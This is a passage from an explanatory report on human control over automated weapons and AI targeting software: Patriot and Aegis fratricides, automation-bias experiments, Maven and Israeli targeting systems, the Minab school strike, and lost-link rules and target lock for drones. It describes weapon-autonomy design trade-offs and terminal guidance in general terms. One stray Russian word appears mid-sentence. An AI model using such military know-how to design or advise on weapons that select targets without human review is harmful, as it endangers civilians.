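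An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced no punishments.

### Causes and remedies

The British inquiry found eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. Several lay in decisions that people had made long before that night:

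- Engineers had based the software's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had.
- The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms. Had this crew waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
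- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio, and could not see the wider air picture.
- Nobody had loaded one of the two IFF codes that the battery needed. The Tornado's own IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

The other Tornado's IFF was working, according to The Cove, so a crew with a full air picture could have seen that the supposed missile was flying alongside a friendly jet. The board made 12 recommendations, and the head of RAF Strike Command added that controllers should check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and that the cockpit warning should work in every kind of failure. Britain also took steps to fit new IFF sets to all its Tornados.

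The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and certainly or probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. With so many friendly aircraft flying, many alarms would be false even if the software were very accurate. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. Two of the eleven tracks that Patriot units actually fired on were false, or 18%. Training crews to trust the system would make sense in the kind of war it was designed for, a massed missile attack with few friendly aircraft around.

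The board criticised the encrypted form of IFF, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared much less information than people assumed, leaving a battery "very much alone". It recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and a way of operating Patriot that gave the crew more oversight and control. This new way of operating would require new software, displays and training.

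The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units launched nothing more in that war. This made another fratricide very unlikely, but ballistic missiles often arrive before a distant headquarters can respond, and Hawley thought the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot launches when Hawley wrote in 2017.

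The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks to the chain of engagement decisions, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and its personnel rules still required people to change jobs before they became experts. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

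### The difficulty of staying alert

The Army's inquiry into crew performance began when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded its air defence centre, asked by e-mail how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory took on the question. He had warned the Army about the problem in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an officer on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

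Psychologists have studied lapses of attention during monitoring tasks since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines, so he asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

Patriot operators have a harder job than Mackworth's subjects did, because they must not only notice that something is wrong but also work out what the computer is doing and why, and then decide whether to overrule it. Operators who have been watching the system run itself are slow to do this because they have not followed the air battle closely enough to recognise what is out of place. After months of correct classifications, they also come to see checking as a waste of time. Researchers later called the result automation bias, and it also affects people who approve targets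 on a screen. Simulators help only partly, because instructors find it hardest to invent the situations that call for intervention.

Hawley concludes that people are very poor at supervising automatic systems and that asking them to do it reliably is often unreasonable. Pentagon rules had long required "positive human control" of air and missile defences without clearly defining it. In his experience, officials considered the rule satisfied if a "warm body" was at the console. He says that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

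He has worked closely with one weapon for most of his career, and there is no comparable public record for Aegis or Phalanx crews, but his conclusions match the two shootdowns. He thinks a high degree of automation is necessary against a mass of ballistic missiles, when an operator who trusts the system too little and interferes too much could be as dangerous as one who trusts it blindly. He wants crews who have learned from hard cases when to doubt the system.

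### Errors with a person in control

Having people make more of the decisions than they did in the Patriot cases does not always prevent accidents. People made more of them aboard the American cruiser Vincennes, in one of the worst accidents involving a modern air defence system. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

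The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and was heading towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. The identification equipment briefly registered a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because an operator had to move the equipment's listening range by hand to follow the target and may have left it on the airfield. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. In the half minute before Rogers decided to fire, a sailor reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. It was in fact climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet when Rogers ordered two missiles fired.

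Aegis measured the altitude correctly. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the sensor data were accurate and that the Navy had never claimed Aegis could identify a type of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment". Crowe doubted that the altitude error was decisive, since Rogers had several other reasons to fear an attack. He was also defending his own service, and put the main blame on Iran.

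The captain of the Vincennes had largely correct data and several times as long to decide as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, yet his decision killed far more people. This is good evidence that putting a person in the loop does not prevent mistakes, but much weaker evidence that the computer would have done better. Aegis could not recognise an airliner, and a rule to engage any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would have destroyed this one too.

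Human and machine error are also harder to separate than they appear. The ship's large screen did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe asked for a way to display this. Correct data were of limited use to a crew who had to piece them together from several displays during a gunfight. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that flaws in how the military developed its software contributed to both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents.

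A similar accident happened on another Aegis cruiser 36 years later. In December 2024 the Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea when it fired at two F/A-18s coming in to land. The first crew ejected just before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Gettysburg's watch had marked the two aircraft as unknown, and wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that the ship's IFF and data link to other units were working.

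One of the aircrew radioed "Stop shooting at us". Humans formally had control after launch, but the officer running the watch for the strike group gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes, by which time both missiles had finished their flights.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators mainly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the crew relied too heavily on the ship's technology. The cruiser had been with the carrier group for only seven of the previous 45 days. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Much of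 this repeats the two boards' recommendations after 2003, when the failures were also in identification, shared data and training.

### Whether air defence has lowered the standard of control

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, the political scientists Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as militaries automated more tasks, operators became passive supervisors with jobs that were small but "impossibly complex". At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, and this kind of supervision causes no scandal. Bode and Watts say it has become the accepted idea of adequate human control without any government having argued for it. They fear that it will undermine the UN talks, where many governments want a stricter rule.

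One proposal is that operators should understand how a system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know what is happening around them, and be able to question its output before force is used. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three counts, because they had little training in false alarms, no wider air picture and about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The usual military answer is that there is too little time. An article in War on the Rocks makes this case for ship self-defence systems. It argues that a person in the loop sometimes does worse than the system alone, and that human control can be an illusion that distracts from other ways of making weapons safe. On this view, people control the weapon beforehand, when they choose the mode, write the rules and keep friendly aircraft away. Bode and Watts reply in effect that this earlier control is not enough,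 because the operator's role at the moment of use is what counts.

Applied strictly, their test would forbid Phalanx's automatic mode, since nobody can scrutinise a target in five seconds. Few navies would accept that, and it might not make civilians safer, because Phalanx fires only at things very close to a warship. Their argument is much stronger against Patriot. The Army первоначально advised against the automatic mode, then adopted it for Scuds, and by 2003 was using it with many friendly aircraft overhead. This is the gradual slide they describe, but it could be reversed. After two shootdowns, the Air Force took back the authority to fire and kept it for at least 14 years.

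### Sentry guns and drones

The argument from speed does not apply to guns that guard a border against people. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second takes about 22 minutes to cover two kilometres, which gives a guard ample time to look at a camera image.

South Korean companies have built two well-known sentry guns. Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 for the demilitarised zone between the Koreas. Early reports said it could fire by itself, but a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes in 2010 that it could not. DoDAAM's Super aEgis II finds and tracks people by day or night from more than two kilometres away. Simon Parkin reported for the BBC in 2015 that an operator had to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate command to fire. A DoDAAM engineer, Jungsuk Park, told him the original version could fire automatically, but that all the company's customers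 had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake.

This account comes from one engineer, whose company has an interest in reassuring the public, and he did not name the customers who asked. It is plausible because the buyers gave up very little. Their guards had time to decide, and someone approaching a gun at an air base is far more likely to be a lost worker than an enemy. But the lock is a product feature, and the company says the gun worked without it, so a later buyer who wanted automatic fire would face no great technical obstacle.

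Attack drones fall between these cases. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at about 50 metres a second, so it takes 100 seconds to cover five kilometres. One operator can easily approve a shot at a single drone, but not at dozens arriving together night after night. In May 2025 United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, presented Sky Sentinel, a gun turret that finds, tracks and fires at drones with very little human involvement. United24 said that a prototype had shot down several Shaheds, but that claim does not include a rate of false alarms, the figure that mattered most for Patriot.

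Friendly aircraft will often share the sky with the drones. On 2 March 2026, during Iranian missile and drone attacks, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members survived. Central Command at first mentioned only Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, which would mean that a pilot had fired.

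## Human approval of targets proposed by software

Planners can usually take hours or days to decide whether to bomb a building, because it doesn't move, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute to decide. The American and Israeli armed forces both say that people, not software, make these decisions. But software now finds and ranks many of their targets, and can do so much faster than people can check the results.

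### From sensor data to strike

Specialists call such software a *decision support system*. It combines material such as satellite images, social media posts and intercepted messages, and recommends military actions, including targets. The Pentagon's main one is the Maven Smart System. Google began the work around 2017 but declined to renew its contract after employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over.

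A target proposed by Maven goes through six stages:

1. Sensors supply the data. At US Central Command, 179 live feeds go into Maven, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*.
2. Models produce a ranked list. Recognition software marks objects in images. Language models sort through text, among them Claude, whose maker Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026 over conditions of use. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven picked out top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons.
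3. An analyst checks the target against other intelligence.
4. A lawyer considers distinction, proportionality and precautions.
5. A commander, or an operator acting for one, clicks to approve or reject the target.
6. A crew fires at the coordinates. A cruise missile on its way to a barracks does not check whether the building is still a barracks.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a video quoted by ABC 17 News that this work used to take eight or nine systems. Moving data between them was slow, but each transfer gave another person a chance to notice a mistake.

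This process easily passes an in-the-loop test because a person approves every strike. It also falls largely outside the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because Maven launches nothing and a person who approves a target from its list counts as having selected it. If a commander approved every proposal without reading it, the software would in effect choose the targets, but the strikes would still count as human decisions. The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" might cover such a case, but it sets no minimum time for an approval and does not specify what the commander must have seen.

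### The time available for each target

If software proposes N targets a day and R people each spend H hours reviewing them, each target gets 60RH/N minutes. Hvylya reports that Maven has raised American capacity from 100 targets a day to 5,000. On the first day of the Iran war it suggested about 1,000, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The table applies the formula to these figures, assuming a staff of 20 analysts, four lawyers and one commander who each work 12 hours:

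| Targets a day | Analyst's check | Legal review | Commander's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 | 3 minutes | 35 seconds | 9 seconds |

The staff numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same pattern. Hiring more analysts does not give more time to the commander, who has the least time and the most responsibility. The force would need about 70 commanders to give each of 5,000 targets ten minutes of a commander's attention.

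The newsletter *Measuring the Machines that Kill* says that Maven raised the number of decisions per hour from 30 to 80, and that the aspiration is 1,000. One person alone would have two minutes for each decision at 30 per hour, 45 seconds at 80 and 3.6 seconds at 1,000. Nobody can weigh evidence in 3.6 seconds, so a force working at that speed would have to share the decisions among many people or approve targets in batches.

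These averages can overstate the problem. Planners prepare many targets long before a war, and a commander can reasonably rely on their work. A missile launcher in open desert also needs less thought than a house in a town. But a quick approval is only as sound as the earlier work, and the commander has no time to check whether that work is still up to date.

The Cove describes a hypothetical case in which an ally's software recommends a target to an Australian commander with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, 30 of which go to the legal officer. If the score is accurate, about six in every hundred such recommendations are wrong, but the score does not show which ones. The Cove suggests that the legal officer first ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI".

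### Experiments on automation bias

Extra time helps only if people use it to check the software's proposals. Two experiments published in 2024 used military-style tasks to test for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily.

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, the participants' confidence in themselves and the description of the adviser's abilities also affected how much they relied on the advice. The experiment cannot show what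 training would do, including whether a short familiarisation course is worse than none, because the researchers measured people's knowledge of AI and did not assign it.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then asked them to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire on it. A robot told them whether it agreed. Its answers were random, but when it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

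Neither experiment recreated a targeting staff. The participants were members of the public, no lives depended on their answers, and Holbrook's volunteers could compare the robot's answer only with a fading memory. Trained analysts can look at the picture again, but they may also have seen the software be right for months, which is how Patriot crews learned to stop checking. The experiments show that the bias is real and can be large, but they do not show how large it would be in a wartime headquarters.

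The share of errors that reviewers catch matters a great deal. Suppose two staffs each review 1,000 proposed targets, 50 of which are wrong, and both report that a person approved every strike. A staff that catches 90% of the errors lets five through, while one that catches 20% lets 40 through.

### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

Israel has used two systems, the Gospel and Lavender, to propose buildings and people, respectively, as targets. Lieutenant General Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until 2023, said that the Gospel could produce 100 targets a day, while human analysts had produced about 50 a year, according to the newsletter *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, the software sent reports to analysts, who decided whether each one described a valid target, and a more senior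 intelligence officer could then confirm the strike.

Accounts differ on how thoroughly Israeli officers checked Lavender's output. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had at one point marked 37,000 people, that officers spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising an attack, and that around 10% of the names were wrong. The Israeli armed forces confirmed that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. They said their systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and that the figures were "baseless in fact".

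At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes per name, the review would take more than two years of eight-hour days without a day off. The list contained 3,700 mistakes if 10% of the names were wrong, or 370 if the true rate was 1%.

The official reply contradicts the sources less than it appears to. It describes the system as designed to aid analysis, which could be true even if the analysis took 20 seconds, and the statement as quoted in The Cove gives no other figure. Six anonymous sources are not enough to establish what happened across the army, whose own records could settle the question. The Cove comments that even on the Israeli account, the checks were not documented well enough for an outsider to review them.

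### The Iran war and the school in Minab

Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

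On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults, and a UN mission later reported 157 deaths. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that old targeting data may have caused the mistake. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

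The American record had for years wrongly listed the Minab school building as a naval facility. The Decoder, citing the LA Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a software tool not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. A recent picture would have raised doubts. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from December 2025 that shows the school walled off from the compound, with people in front of it.

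Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, cites sources who said that critical databases flagged the intelligence on possible Iranian targets as severely out of date. The sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to prepare targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published before the warnings came to light, argued that the use of old intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires.

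Much of this comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not released its findings. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and the command kept it. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed more study. By early July nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full review of the evidence that normally follows a notable strike. The official said the independent inquiry replaced this review, but Cohen's sources said both could have run at the same time. President Trump said he doubted there could be "a conclusive report".

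Accounts differ on the part Maven, a software system, played in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials say that people had given Maven outdated data. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus as saying he believes a person made the final decision.

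All three could be right. Maven may have recommended the site because the database listed a naval facility there, and a person may have approved it for the same reason. In that case the software repeated an old human error, and the approver missed it because both relied on the same record. It is still unclear whether Maven contributed in another way. Commanders who can strike 1,000 targets in a day are under pressure to find that many, and re-verifying each one would have slowed them down.

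On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They apparently spoke at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The announcement listed five witnesses from human rights groups, think tanks and a university. None represented the Pentagon, which uses Maven, or Palantir, which sells it, so neither organisation had to respond to the witnesses.

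### Errors by the software itself

Maven also misidentifies objects for reasons other than old records. In tests it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that snow, thick foliage and decoys hinder the system, and that its accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain. The tests date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are probably better.

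Human approval works much better against misidentification by the software than against outdated data. An analyst who looks at the image can see that the software has labelled a bus as a missile launcher, but an analyst who looks at an outdated record needs a new picture or another source to discover the problem. An additional warning will not stop a commander who has decided to ignore warnings, but the software could enforce a human control requirement by refusing to pass a target on for approval until someone has confirmed the data.

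Investigators can tell these causes apart only if someone kept a record. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

### The case for targeting software

Supporters of using software to propose targets first argue that it is faster. Brigadier General John Cogbill of Central Command told an interviewer that "shortening kill chains is universally good", according to Hvylya. A launcher that fires and drives away can be hit for only a few minutes. The retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people can. This argument is weak when the target is a building such as a school or a barracks, because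 it will still be there the next day.

Software applies the same criteria to every target, while people get tired and copy one another's mistakes. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He gave the order to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he wants it to inform such decisions and never to make them. Consistent software also repeats the same error wherever the same conditions occur.

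The most important claim is that AI could save civilians. *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* discusses whether AI might prevent another Minab. This is plausible because comparing thousands of old satellite images with new ones is tedious for people and well suited to software, and the new wall at Minab was visible from space.

A lower error rate would not by itself mean fewer deaths. Software that halved the rate from 2% to 1% but raised the number of strikes from 100 to 1,000 would increase the number of mistaken strikes from two to ten. Defenders of the software therefore need to show that it reduces civilian deaths per military result achieved, not only per strike.

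The Pentagon could test much of this in peacetime exercises. It could add known errors, such as a hospital with an old military label, to the list of proposed targets and count how many the reviewers catch at 20 targets an hour and at 80. In wartime it could record how long each approval takes, what share of proposals people reject and how old the data behind each proposal is. A very low rejection rate would mean either that the software is excellent or that reviewers are not checking the proposals, and the share of planted errors they catch would show which. To learn whether the software reduces civilian deaths, researchers would also need to compare strikes with and without it against similar targets, using casualty counts from a source other than the unit that fired.

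Since the Minab school strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). It has fewer people to do this work, since its team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the Pentagon's wider programme, which called for live mapping of where civilians are and ended in 2025.

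A July 2026 bill from three members of the House of Representatives would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would guard against software errors, but the outdated record of the Minab school came from people and might have met the requirement. Requiring recent evidence from a separate source would have been more likely to save the school, whether a person or a program examined that evidence.

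## What a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator

Jamming, hills and faulty equipment can all cut the link between a weapon and a distant operator. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when its link fails, and their choice determines how much human control remains in heavily defended areas, where jamming is most likely. The same issue arose with the override switch on Spider, a munition that lay only a kilometre or so from its operator. It arises more often with drones, because they fly much further away and armies now use them in enormous numbers.

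### Four rules for a lost link

A designer can choose among four rules:

- **Abort:** The weapon gives up the attack and destroys itself or crashes somewhere harmless. It never strikes without an operator who could still have stopped it, but the weapon is lost.
- **Wait or return:** The weapon circles until the link recovers, or flies home. The operator has as much control as under the abort rule and may get the weapon back. Circling uses fuel and gives the enemy time to shoot, and a returning drone can lead the enemy to its launch site.
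- **Finish an approved attack:** The weapon carries on against the target that the operator chose before the link failed. A person has still selected the target, but nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside it.
- **Search and attack alone:** The weapon looks for a target itself and attacks whatever its software accepts. The last human decision was to launch it into a certain area with a certain list of targets.

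Designers can combine these rules, for example by having a drone finish an approved attack but return home if it has no approved target.

When a weapon finishes an approved attack without contact, the degree of human control depends on how old the approval is. A small drone approved to attack from 500 metres away, flying at 25 metres a second, strikes 20 seconds after the approval. A long-range drone approved at launch, flying 800 kilometres at 50 metres a second, strikes about four and a half hours after it. In that time, a parked lorry may have left and a family may have moved into the building behind it.

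### Lost links in US policy

In 2012 the US Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", not choose and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition of the policy, which is still the public text, omits this requirement without giving a reason.

The Department of Defense now reaches much the same result through its definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A drone built to start its own search when jammed has such a mode, so senior officials would normally have to approve it. The definitions may have made the old requirement seem redundant, but it specified what engineers had to build and test for, which they now have to work out from a glossary.

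Another clause requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or "obtain additional operator input". A jammed weapon can't obtain input, so it would have to stop in that case. But losing the link does not by itself trigger the clause. If the commander meant the weapon to search a valley alone for 30 minutes, it can go on doing so without contact.

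The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is stricter. Operators must be able to stop an attack even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read literally, this means that a weapon that keeps attacking after jamming has cut off its operator is not operator-supervised, and does not qualify for the directive's exemptions from senior review for supervised defences. A weapon that stops when it loses contact could still qualify. The directive does not bind the CIA, which, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out, has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

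The revision that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could change these rules again. In his memorandum, as quoted by Senator Gallego's office, Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego counts the ability to terminate an attack among the 2023 directive's safeguards.

### What the break-even point proves

In the search-munition example, the operator-controlled weapon with a working link struck its target 83% of the time and a false target 3% of the time. The weapon without an operator struck its target 71% of the time and a false target 23% of the time. If some links fail before the search begins and those weapons abort, the operator-controlled weapon's hit rate falls proportionately, reaching 71% when about 15% of links fail. Above that failure rate, a commander who counted only hits on the intended target would prefer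 the weapon without an operator.

The table adds a third option, a weapon that has an operator but searches alone if the link fails:

| Links that fail | Weapon | Strikes target | Strikes false target | Strikes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Operator | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 15% | Operator; aborts if link fails | 71% | 2% | 27% |
| 15% | Operator; searches alone if link fails | 82% | 6% | 13% |
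| 50% | Operator; aborts if link fails | 42% | 1% | 57% |
| 50% | Operator; searches alone if link fails | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Not applicable | No operator | 71% | 23% | 6% |

At the break-even point, where the two weapons hit their intended targets equally often, the weapon that aborts strikes about two false targets per hundred launches, while the one without an operator strikes 23.

The break-even point is also a weak argument for leaving the operator out. In this example, a link with an autonomous fallback gets more hits and fewer false strikes than no link, as long as some links work. A designer who has fitted a link still has to decide whether the weapon aborts or searches alone when the link fails. For every hundred failed links, aborting produces no strikes, while searching alone produces 71 hits and 23 false strikes, or about one false strike for every three hits. This ratio doesn't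 depend on how often links fail. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the false targets are. If they are rocks and wrecked tanks, searching alone wastes a few munitions, but if they are buses, few commanders could defend it.

The 15% figure also depends on how common false targets are. If they are four times as common, the operator-controlled weapon still scores more hits until half of all links fail. If they are rare, it scores slightly fewer even with a perfect link. The 15% figure is useful as an illustration, but it is a poor basis for a rule because the operator's error rates are assumed.

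The former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks argues for letting weapons work alone. American forces are preparing for a war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which he thinks makes autonomous weapons more important. In his view, the human judgment that counts is the decision to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. This is persuasive for a search of open sea where intelligence has found only enemy warships, but less so near a town. If weapons fall back to autonomy when they lose contact, the enemy can also choose when the operator loses control by switching on a jammer.

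A weapon that finishes an approved attack after losing its link avoids much of this trade-off. Suppose that one link in ten fails before the search, and another four in ten fail only when the weapon is diving at its target. If the weapon aborts whenever it loses its link, it hits 42% of the time. If it finishes approved attacks and aborts the rest, it hits 75% of the time and strikes a false target less than 3% of the time. Links often fail late because defenders put jammers near what they protect, and hills and buildings block the signal as a drone descends. Drone pilots in Ukraine have roughly this problem, and one answer there has been a drone that finishes an approved attack by itself.

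### Target lock in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine depend on a pilot who watches video from the drone's camera. According to CSIS, one small drone's strike typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. If jamming or terrain cuts the link, most such drones fall out of the sky or drift off course. *Target lock*, also called terminal guidance, lets a drone complete its attack anyway:

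1. The pilot flies towards the target and finds it on the video.
2. The pilot marks it, usually by placing a box over it on the screen.
3. Software on the drone stores what is inside the box and looks for the same thing in each new frame.
4. The software measures how far the target is from the point the drone is heading for, and steers to close the gap.
5. If the video or control signal disappears, the drone continues by itself until impact.

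The camera limits the distance at which a weapon's software can lock onto a target. If the picture is 640 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view, a seven-metre vehicle seen from the side fills about 11 pixels at 200 metres and only two at a kilometre, too few for software to follow reliably. A lens with a 30-degree view raises the count at a kilometre to about eight pixels but shows the pilot less of the surroundings. Makers tend to advertise lock ranges of a few hundred metres to a couple of kilometres, but these figures mean little without the size of the target, the lens and the weather.

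People still choose the targets in most of these attacks. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, reports that pilots still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last part of the flight. According to the article, full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from August, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, describes drones that can complete their mission after Russian jamming has cut off the operator.

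US policy would count target lock as semi-autonomous, because its definition includes terminal guidance towards targets that an operator has selected. The classification is harder when the drone loses sight of the target, perhaps because the vehicle has driven behind a barn. Software that follows only the marked image can abandon the lock, but software that also recognises types of vehicle might lock on to a different tank, or to a tractor that resembles one. The drone has then selected a new target, although the pilot's screen showed an ordinary lock a few seconds earlier. Whether a drone is semi-autonomous can therefore depend on a setting that controls how persistently it searches for a lost target.

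The most striking hit rate comes from Shield AI, an American company that sells "AI pilots", its name for the software and the computer that runs it. It has shipped hundreds of them to Ukraine for one-way attack drones. *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* (Newdick, 2026) quotes the company's president, Brandon Tseng, as saying that ten out of ten of these drones now hit their targets, compared with one in ten before. He did not say how many flights he was counting, or what kinds of target and jamming were involved. Even ten real hits in ten attempts would be weak evidence, because a drone with a true hit rate of 75% would achieve that in about one of every 18 series of ten. A 2025 CSIS study said autonomous guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, which is also an estimate and not the result of a controlled trial.

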